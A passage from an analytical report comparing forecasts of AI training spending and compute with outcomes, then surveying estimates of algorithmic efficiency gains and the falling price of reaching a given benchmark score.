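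Cotra expected the largest runs to stay secret, and guessed that an unreleased model might already have used two to eight times as much computing as the largest published one. If a secret run exceeds the published ones by that much today, her $1 billion forecast could have been right without anyone outside the company knowing. But she lowered its odds in 2022, when a market downturn hit technology companies.

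### Why the superforecasters expected so little

The superforecasters were reacting partly to a trend that had not continued. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes OpenAI's 2018 finding that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. One XPT team calculated that a 2021 training run would have had to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to stay on trend, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model of 2020, had cost $4.6 million. The same team noted that staying on trend would soon cost more than the entire budget of the biggest companies.

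They were right to reject it, but they overcorrected by treating spending as almost flat. Several forecasters wrote that training costs had stayed around $10 million for years, and multiplied that by a modest factor. They also expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the demand for larger models, and they thought a shortage of text would limit developers. Some suspected that companies had been spending for status and would soon spend less.

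A slower trend fitted the record much better. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that costs grew about 3.1-fold a year between 2009 and July 2022, with a 90% interval of roughly 2.3 to 3.6. At that rate, the cost of the most expensive training run would have risen from $10 million in October 2022 to about $115 million by the end of 2024. Making this forecast did not require foreseeing ChatGPT. Trend extrapolation also did well in the wider tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across the 38 questions with known outcomes, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

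In an online discussion of the results, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo severely criticised the spending forecasts. He said that even the most aggressive forecaster expected a training run to cost $70 million in 2025 and that figure to take more than six years to double, reaching only $140 million by 2032. He found this baffling given the cost of GPT-4 and Microsoft's billion-dollar investment in OpenAI in 2019, about half of which he said was for computing.

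He later corrected himself. Hadshar had calculated the doubling time as an average from the forecasts for 2024 and 2050, and the forecasts had faster growth in the earlier years. The actual high forecast for 2030 was $250 million and the median was $100 million. From $35 million in 2024, that median implies a doubling time of about four years, not the 8.4 years in Hadshar's comparison. His correction didn't address another problem, which is that the high figures are medians of each forecaster's 95th percentile, not the figures of the most aggressive forecaster, so about half of the group allowed for something higher.

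Kokotajlo still thought his criticism was basically right, and he was right on the central point, since the median forecast for 2030 was about what Altman said GPT-4 had cost. Another participant in the discussion replied that the forecasters had written in 2022, before ChatGPT and Microsoft's larger investment. They could not be expected to know about GPT-4, whose training Kokotajlo dated to 2022 and whose cost was not yet public, but that doesn't justify a high case for 2030 of only two and a half times that cost.

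The experts in the tournament first forecast much higher spending than the superforecasters did, then lowered their forecasts during the discussions, which made them less accurate. Only five or six of those who answered these questions specialised in AI, so the result is weak evidence of what AI researchers expected.

### Company budgets and the size of one run

Cotra instead based her figures on what companies could afford. A $1 billion training run in 2025 would require spending to double about every six months. For later years, she noted that Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each had more than $100 billion in cash, and that a large technology company could borrow perhaps 10% to 50% of its market value for a promising enough project. She concluded that by 2040 a company might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one AI project, including about $100 billion on computing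 for the final training run.

Her reasoning has held up better than the $1 billion figure. Epoch AI, on a page updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, doubling every six and a half months. Poleg's chart shows a slower rise, tenfold since GPT-4, which amounts to doubling about once a year. Running records can lag behind a fitted trend, and outsiders can estimate costs only for models whose developers disclose enough about them.

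Total spending on AI chips is far larger than the cost of a single training run. The $60.1 billion that companies spent on them in the last quarter of 2025 would have paid for about 150 training runs at $400 million each. Most of those chips do other work, including running models for customers. Epoch AI found in March 2026 that even within research, final training runs account for a minority of computing costs. Cotra had allowed for this, estimating that a whole project might cost two to ten times as much as the computing for its final run. At that ratio, a project with a $400 million final run would cost between $0.8 billion and $4 billion. Cotra's forecast of a billion dollars by 2025 was for the final run alone, but someone who remembers it as "a billion-dollar model by 2025" may count the whole project and think the forecast came true.

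### Training efficiency on an image test

XPT also included a question on how much training efficiency would improve on ImageNet, the image-recognition test that Hernandez and Brown had used. Efficiency was measured by how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. That amount had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019. One team calculated that, at the same pace, the factor would reach 382 by 2024 and 9,768 by 2030.

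The superforecasters expected a slightly slower pace, with the computing needed halving every 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030. This was the only input on which they were bolder than Cotra, who expected 2 to 3.5 years. Cotra had lengthened the historical halving time because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but could not yet do so for transformative AI. When Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' figure by a similar amount, it came to 2.7 years, in the middle of Cotra's range, so most of the disagreement arose because they and Cotra were answering different questions.

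An Epoch AI analysis published in December 2022 found a historical halving time of nine months, faster than either forecast. The analysis doesn't settle the XPT question, which ran to 2030 and depended on a public leaderboard that researchers had largely stopped using. One team noticed that nobody had submitted an entry. With so few people still working on training an old image classifier efficiently, the official record could stay the same while efficiency improved elsewhere.

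### The total amount of training compute

Training compute depends on both price and spending, so we can use forecasts of it to test expectations about both at once. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) opened to the public on a forecasting site in January 2021 and covers several dates, the last at the end of 2030. A petaFLOPS-day is the work that a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second does in a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

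One forecast for an early date had a median of 17,000 petaFLOPS-days, with the middle half of the probability between 7,700 and 37,300. Metaculus has shown the final result as 13,500 at one time and 321,000 at another. The median is close to the first figure but lower than the second by a factor of about 19.

The smaller result is almost certainly the right match. Metaculus gave the forecast a positive score, which means it did better than spreading the probability evenly over the whole range. That would be very hard with a result of 321,000, far out in the forecast's upper tail. The order of the results also supports this match. The size of the largest run ever can only increase, so the three known results of 13,500, 31,700 and 321,000 must belong to successively later dates. On this evidence, the public forecast for the first date was slightly too high.

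Forecasters were more cautious about later dates. Metaculus gives a median of 71.9 million petaFLOPS-days, or 6.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, for what must be the final date. That is 224 times the last result, 321,000, which Metaculus had recorded by October 2024. To reach the median at the end of 2030, the record would have to grow at most 2.4-fold a year, and to reach even the upper quartile, a billion petaFLOPS-days, at most 3.7-fold. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the record would pass the median within three and a half years. Forecasters clearly expected a slowdown, and they may yet be right. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* is about whether anyone will use 10²⁷ FLOP, 36 times the last Metaculus result, before June 2027.

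Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar gives the training compute that Cotra and the superforecasters implied:

| Forecast | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Implied training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra in 2020, for 2025 | $1 billion | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Cotra's 2020 spending with her 2022 price | $1 billion | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |
| XPT median, for the end of 2024 | $35 million | 7.0 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
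| XPT high case, for the end of 2024 | $70 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

These products are only rough estimates, particularly for XPT, whose price forecast refers to the cheapest processor in a shop at its rated speed. The last Metaculus result is 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year for one to two years after that, the largest run at the end of 2025 would be between 1.4 × 10²⁶ and 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's original forecast falls inside that range because her low estimate of price-performance and her high estimate of spending roughly cancelled out. Correcting her price estimate while keeping her spending estimate of $1 billion would have made her forecast of training compute much worse.

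The superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 almost equals a record set by that October, so their error in the level was modest, but their error in the growth rate was much larger. Even if price-performance had doubled every two years from their 2024 figure, the $100 million training run they forecast for 2030 would have used only 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute growing fivefold a year would reach that amount less than two years after the last Metaculus result.

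The superforecasters therefore underestimated both price-performance and spending, and their error on spending matters more. At Epoch AI's current rates, training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.5-fold, so higher spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale. Cotra expected computing to be somewhat more expensive than it became and developers to spend more on a single training run than they are known to have spent. Her 2020 inputs would still have given readers little reason to be surprised by the amount of computing used to train the largest models of 2025.

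## How much less computing a given result needs each year

Prices and budgets determine how much arithmetic goes into training a model, but the model's ability also depends on algorithmic efficiency, which researchers have to estimate. They can train models with old and new methods and count the operations, fit a statistical model to published results, or place many models on one scale of ability and compare the compute used to train them. These three approaches give central estimates of 1.7× to 6× a year. Some people use "algorithmic efficiency" more broadly, for how fast others catch up with an existing model, and that can give 60×.

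### Retraining old and new methods

The most direct way to measure this is to retrain old and new programs. Hernandez and Brown trained their own copy of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, which had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images. They then trained later programs, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to reach the same score. By 2019, the most efficient program needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations in each pass. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency rose 1.7× a year.

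Small choices about training affect the estimated efficiency gain. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets the size of a program's adjustments at each stage of training, which often made the later programs look two to four times as efficient.

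A bigger limitation is that the 16-month halving time comes from one task. The same paper reports that the computing needed for machine translation fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. So the 16-month figure, which Cotra used in her 2020 model, was already long for language.

Retraining also can't measure progress towards abilities that no older method had. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet, or whether they could have matched it at all. Hernandez and Brown thought such breakthroughs might have cut the compute needed by a factor of 100 or more, in which case 44× badly understates the progress.

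*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a roughly equivalent comparison for language models. GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. nanochat, a small project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. The essay attributes about sixfold of that to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 100, or 1.9× a year. It gives rough guesses of 8× from better training data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from tuning to the hardware, but nobody has measured these separately.

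### Fitting a scaling law

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected known scores for how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text in standard collections. They used existing scores because retraining every important model would cost far too much. The newer models were generally larger and had more training data, so the researchers had to work out how much of the improvement came from this growth and how much from better methods.

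They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error to its size and training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each token count for more with every year that passes:

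effective N = N × e^(a × years), effective D = D × e^(b × years)

If a 2020 model predicts text better than a 2015 model with the same size and data, the equation attributes the difference to the passage of time, through a and b. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is the sum of the growth rates of effective N and effective D. The compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore multiplied by about 2.7 each year (1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to 3. The conference version, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, has the same central estimate but a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year.

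The regression can include far more models than anyone could retrain, but it can't easily separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, because both increased together. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. Some versions, which let newer methods change how steeply error falls as models grow, fitted the data almost as well as the preferred version, which assumes the benefit is the same at every size. This leaves open the important question of whether better methods help large models more than small ones.

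The regression also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at a given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower. A halving time nine times as long would mean a gain of only about 1.1× a year. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

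Ho and colleagues also did a simpler check without the equation. They picked three well-known models and looked at how much compute later models needed to match each one. The halving times were 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months, so the choice of model alone changed the answer by up to a factor of 2.5.

### Linking benchmarks

Predicting Wikipedia text is not what most people want from a language model, and individual benchmarks rarely last long enough to show a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets round this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one ability score per model. It then relates that score, C, to training compute, F:

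C = k × log F + b

The ability gained from more compute when the methods stay the same is k, and the quality of the methods is b. To estimate k, Ho and his co-authors needed models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

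Because k is the divisor inside an exponent, a modest change in it has a large effect on the result:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly saving in compute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2–10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50×) |

The full range is therefore 1× to 50×, where 1× means no progress. Ho and his co-authors were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Their central estimate was higher, at 9×, when they followed the models with the best methods rather than the most able models, which may owe their lead to large budgets.

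Benchmark scores reflect post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or teaches it to reason at length. Developers rarely publish how much compute this takes, so none of the three methods accounts for it well. Ho's essay for Epoch AI collects published estimates whose error bars span 1.1× to 300× a year, and offers 10× as a best guess once post-training is included. He had doubts about that figure too, because it would make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although the two designs aren't very different.

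### Testing one technique at a time

If efficiency grew several-fold a year, researchers should be able to find the techniques responsible and measure how much compute each one saves. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI, describes tests on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Josephson's team measured compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the model would need to reach the same prediction error without the technique. Three widely used improvements together gave a gain of about 3.5×.

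Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this more thoroughly. They took a small, modern model and replaced its components one by one with older versions. Most of the changes since 2012 had each cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The individual savings multiplied to 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×, so multiplying such results exaggerates progress. Even after including generous estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and a design called mixture of experts, they reached only about 76×.

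Extending the trend found by Ho and colleagues from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold reduction in the computing needed for a given result. They had warned that no pair of models in their data showed a reduction that large. The experiments left a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

Most of the missing progress may come from techniques that save little in a small model and a lot in a large one. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, from 2019. A model stores intermediate results as a text grows. The standard design keeps a separate set for each of many parallel components, called attention heads, while multi-query attention keeps one shared set. In a small model, everything fits in the chip's memory with either design, and Josephson's team measured a training gain of about 1×, which means no improvement. In a large model working on long texts, the stored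 results can fill the memory, so shrinking them becomes very valuable. Much of that value comes from running the model rather than training it, so a count of training FLOP would miss it.

The Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, is a better example of a training gain that grows with scale. It replaced an older design called the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, the Transformer's advantage reached 352×, even with an early recipe.

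A 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between larger models and more training data also saved more compute at larger scales. An influential 2020 study had concluded that model size should grow much faster than data. The later study, known as Chinchilla after the model it produced, found that the two should grow at the same rate. Ho and colleagues calculated that the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 at the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model.

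Gundlach and colleagues estimate the Chinchilla saving at 3.7× for 2023. Multiplying this by the Transformer's 352× and by 2.6× for improvements that work equally well at any size gives a total of about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. That is short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5, which better data might explain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total depends on training with a lot of compute. The improvements that work at any size average only about 9% a year, far slower than the improvement in chips.

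A yearly efficiency figure therefore depends partly on how fast training compute grows. In one of their illustrations, training compute grows about 4.1-fold a year and modern models gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to the LSTM. At those rates, a tenfold increase in compute slightly more than doubles the modern models' advantage. If compute grew fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has for frontier language models, measured efficiency would rise by about 1.7× a year even if nobody invented anything. If spending stayed flat and compute grew only as fast as chips improved, at about 1.5× a year, the gain would be about 1.15×.

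The choice of reference matters just as much, because it can change the reported growth for the same series of models from 63% a year to none. The modern models in this illustration use mixture of experts, which runs only part of the model for each token. They are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so their efficiency relative to it doesn't grow.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that the usual formula, in which efficiency multiplies compute, is wrong. It considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, if compute stopped growing, the gains from algorithms would soon stop too.

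The evidence for scale dependence is seriously limited by its reliance on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the headline result is for a scale about 100,000 times larger. The estimated total has also changed a lot. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a total of 6,930× from Gundlach and colleagues, about twice the figure in their revised paper. The part that doesn't depend on scale is 2.6× in both, so almost all the uncertainty is in the extrapolated part.

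Scale can't be the whole explanation either. Ho points out that models improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily. One important way to improve data is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute the larger model needed. The apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, which DistilBERT depended on.

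Gundlach later estimated in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that, with both data and model size held fixed, progress was about 1.6× a year. This is close to the old rate for image recognition.

### Catching up with an existing model

The highest estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* does this for models released between 2023 and 2025. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the risks of advanced AI.) The analyst took a series of ability levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line through those points.

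The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16× a year. An average weighted by the analyst's judgement of the data gave 57×, which he rounded to 60×. Results for individual levels ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year.

One critic argued online that the result came mainly from two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. The critic said their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so matching them with less compute was easy and was weak evidence of progress at the best companies. This description of Llama has some support. According to Josephson, its final training run took about 30.8 million chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for DeepSeek-V3, which used weaker chips.

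The analyst replied that he had already tested leaving out one model at a time. Llama 3.1 405B was close to the trend, and it wasn't the most influential model at the one level where it counted. When he then reran the analysis without either model, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Several levels that included neither model also showed gains of 17× to 26× a year. The critic accepted that the claim about the two models was wrong.

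The critic's other objections still hold. A method that gives 2× at one level and 30,000× at another is very sensitive to small choices. Newer models may also do better because developers tuned them for the benchmarks, or because test questions leaked into the training data. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, which moves part of the computing from training to use, where this measure doesn't count it.

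The analyst and the critic ended up closer than the 60× in the title suggests. The analyst's overall estimate was 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The critic agreed that 3× was too low for catching up, and forecast that the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026. The analyst also thought a fall of that size was quite likely, but the critic expected the index to overstate the real gain.

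Catching up should be faster than progress at the frontier. A follower knows that the result is possible, can often read how others achieved it, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. A 16-fold reduction in the computing followers need therefore doesn't mean that the leading company's next model will use computing 16 times as efficiently.

### Which of these is faster than expected

The estimates differ so much that compounding them for a few years gives very different total reductions in the computing needed. The last column assumes that each rate holds for five years.

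| What is measured | Saving per year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques that work at any scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.09× | 1.5× |
| Matching AlexNet on images (Hernandez and Brown) | 1.7× | 13× |
| Gains over the LSTM as compute grows (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1× | 41× |
| Predicting text (Ho and colleagues) | 2.7× | 140× |
| Combined benchmark score (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 6× | 7,800× |
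| Catching up with an existing model (MIRI) | 16–60× | 1 million to 780 million× |

Work published in the second half of 2026 hasn't narrowed this range. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites 3× to 60× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four existing estimates and adds no new measurement. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, has no general estimate of the rate newer than Ho's February essay.

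One of the pooled estimates is for running models rather than training them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of running models improves about 3× a year, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. The October paper treats this as consistent with the training figure, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the match is a coincidence, because the savings in running models come mostly from distilling large models into small ones.

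Every central estimate in the table except the first shows efficiency growing faster than both Cotra and the superforecasters expected. Cotra's expected halving time of 2 to 3.5 years amounts to growth of 1.2× to 1.4× a year, and the superforecasters' 1.6 years for the ImageNet test amounts to about 1.5×. The most careful conclusion is that efficiency rose faster than these forecasters expected on tasks that developers worked hard on, while compute was growing quickly. For a developer with a small, fixed amount of compute, progress may have been slower than they expected.

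Hernandez and Brown reported in 2020 that most researchers who discussed the 44-fold gain with them found it surprisingly high. This is only an impression, since none of those researchers is on record with a figure, but the gain that surprised them corresponds to one of the lowest rates in the table.

The evidence that efficiency growth has sped up is much weaker. Published estimates rose from 1.7× in 2020 to 2.7× in 2024 and 6× in 2025, but each used a different task and method, so they don't form a trend. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace within their data by comparing the periods before and after five different years. Only the split at 2017 showed a pronounced difference, and they didn't consider the results strong evidence of a speed-up.

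Double counting can also make progress look faster. Suppose a company adds chips, and the share of their top speed that it can use falls from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers restore the share to 60%, the company may call that a 1.5× gain from better algorithms. An outsider, seeing more chips and the same utilisation as before, would already have counted the whole improvement as compute growth. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that Amodei's estimate of 4× a year includes gains of this kind.

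The share of effective compute growth attributed to efficiency also depends on the estimate used. If training compute grows fivefold a year, efficiency accounts for 23% of the total on a logarithmic scale at Gundlach's 1.6× a year, 38% at 2.7× and 53% at 6×. If the efficiency gains depend on scale, some of that share is due to the growth in compute, and therefore mostly to companies' willingness to spend more.

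## What it costs to obtain a given level of ability

Only a few companies train large language models. Everyone else pays to use them, usually by the token, with a higher price for text the model writes than for text the customer sends. To measure the price of a fixed capability, researchers choose a test score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a line to the logarithms of those prices. The slope gives the yearly fall. This price can fall quickly even if no company changes the price of an existing model, because newer models reach the same score for less.

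### Price per token

In 2025, Epoch AI used this method on six benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science. GPT-4 scored 33% on it in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored 53% and cost $0.12. The price of reaching GPT-4's score had fallen 312-fold in 21 months, or about 27× a year. The fitted line for the same data falls faster, at 40× a year, because it starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

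Across all benchmarks and scores, prices fell by between 9× and 900× a year, with a median of 50×, or 200× on data since January 2024. But the fastest rates come from very short records. The 900× rate is the fitted trend for the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, which fell across four models from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens between May and December 2024. A 900-fold fall over a full year would have required a price below one cent by May 2025. Epoch AI warned that the fastest drops were also the most recent, so it was less clear that they would last.

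The measured rate of price decline also depends on the starting date. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* quotes a figure from Stanford's AI Index that the price of GPT-3.5's level of performance fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. Epoch AI's table has the same two prices in the same months, so the two sources shouldn't count as independent evidence. The price fell 280-fold overall, but the first tenfold drop came within a few months, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2. The price fell about 22× a year measured from November 2022, but only about 8× a year measured from March 2023.

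### From tokens to finished tasks

A customer's bill also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the customer pays for all of that writing. In this invented example, only the output tokens cost anything:

| | Older model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Tokens written for the task | 500 | 20,000 |
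| Bill for the task | $0.005 | $0.02 |

The price per token falls tenfold, but the bill rises fourfold because the new model produces 40 times as many tokens. The customer saves money only if the new model produces fewer than ten times as many tokens as the old one.

Token prices can also miss savings that come from using fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% right in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. The total cost fell only about threefold, which implies that the price per token was nearly three times as high for GPT-5.2.

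*The Price of Progress* therefore measures the cost of running a whole benchmark. It multiplies the lowest available token prices by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests. The prices come from copies of the website of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, which the Internet Archive saved between April 2024 and November 2025. The largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models, and the smallest, for the programming test SWE-bench Verified, has 21 prices for 19 models.

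They then fitted this equation separately for each benchmark:

log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × years

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y ÷ (1 − Y)), so a gain from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost when the score stays the same. The main results leave out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since a customer shopping for value would have no reason to choose it.

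The cost of reaching a given level of ability fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on AIME, a mathematics competition. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7, but its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost there may not have fallen.

### Hardware, competition and algorithms

To separate the causes of falling prices, *The Price of Progress* compares price trends for all models with those for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so none should be able to charge much more than it costs to run. If prices fall faster when closed models are included, the difference is a rough measure of shrinking profit margins. The paper then removes the effect of better hardware, using an Epoch AI estimate that a given amount of computing performance gets 30% cheaper each year, and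 attributes the rest to algorithms.

| Yearly fall in cost | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Competition (first row ÷ second) | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Algorithms (what remains) | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The first row is the product of the last three. Any error in the other two factors distorts the figure for algorithms. If sellers of open-weight models also cut their margins, for example, the method would count the cut as algorithmic progress.

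The choice of models matters even more. When the analysis included open-weight models that were poor value, the cost on GPQA Diamond fell by only 1.2× a year, less than its estimate for hardware alone. The threefold gain from algorithms therefore applies to the best-value models, and most of the open-weight models in the sample improved much less.

### Why the best results became more expensive

While the cost of a fixed score was falling, the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. *The Price of Progress* explains how both can happen. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

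Some of the progress on benchmarks came from spending more on each answer. Among the best-value models, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast with the cost of the run held constant. The effect was smaller on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that costs per task have risen because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that leading models cost roughly 3% of what a person would on tasks of the length that the models complete half the time, and that this share hasn't grown.

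### The estimate of thirteenfold a year

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a new estimate, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, that the cost of whole answers at a given level of ability was falling 13× a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that they used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games, with data from 2023 onwards. Costs fell by 50% to 52% a quarter in mathematics, or 16× to 19× a year, and by 39% to 43% a quarter in games, or 7× to 9× a year.

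How fast costs fall seems to depend more on how recently a model first reached a given score than on the subject. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that costs fell 66% a quarter just after a model first reached a score, but 32% a quarter two years later. Those rates amount to about 75× and 5× a year. One possible explanation is that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up, but Emberson and Roodman didn't test this. *The Price of Progress* also found that costs fell 31× a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7× for the lowest.

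This makes it easy to pick an extreme example. *30 Months on the Exponential* reports that the cost of a correct answer on a science exam fell from 30 cents to four hundredths of a cent, figures that come from this research. Pplware reports the drop as 725-fold in less than 18 months, from o3 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. That is at least 80× a year, about six times the average rate.

These estimates assume that customers always switch to the cheapest model that can do the job, but few do. A cheap model tuned for a test may also match an expensive one on that test but do worse at other work.

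### Prices across the whole market

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall when he looks beyond the cheapest models. He combined 21,024 posted prices with an ability score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks. The simplest price index, which follows individual models from month to month, fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. It misses most of the improvement because a new model usually launches at about the same price as the weaker one it replaces.

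Zhu's main index instead measures how the price of a given ability changed, using an equation that relates each model's price to its ability and the month. By this measure, the price per token fell 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the total fall came in two months, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

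The result also depends heavily on which benchmarks go into the ability score. Zhu flagged six that might be unreliable because their questions may have leaked into training data. With these included, the estimated price decline was between 40% and 59% a year. Removing them left the ranking of his models almost unchanged but reduced the estimate to between 29% and 32%, depending on how he treated errors in the scores.

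He also tried to measure the price of a completed task. All three of his series end in July 2026, but they start in different months and compare prices over windows of different lengths:

| Series starts | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| September 2025 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| March 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

The estimates are positive in some series and negative in others, and every interval includes zero. Zhu withdrew a per-task result reported in the paper's first version. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured each model's tokens per task only once, in summer 2026, so he had to apply those counts to earlier months. His data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, so they can't confirm or refute the 13× estimate.

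| What the study follows | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest token at a fixed score (Epoch AI) | 2021 to early 2025 | 9× to 900× |
| Cheapest answer at a fixed score (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2026 | 13× |
| Benchmark run at a fixed score, best-value models (*The Price of Progress*) | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5× to 12× |
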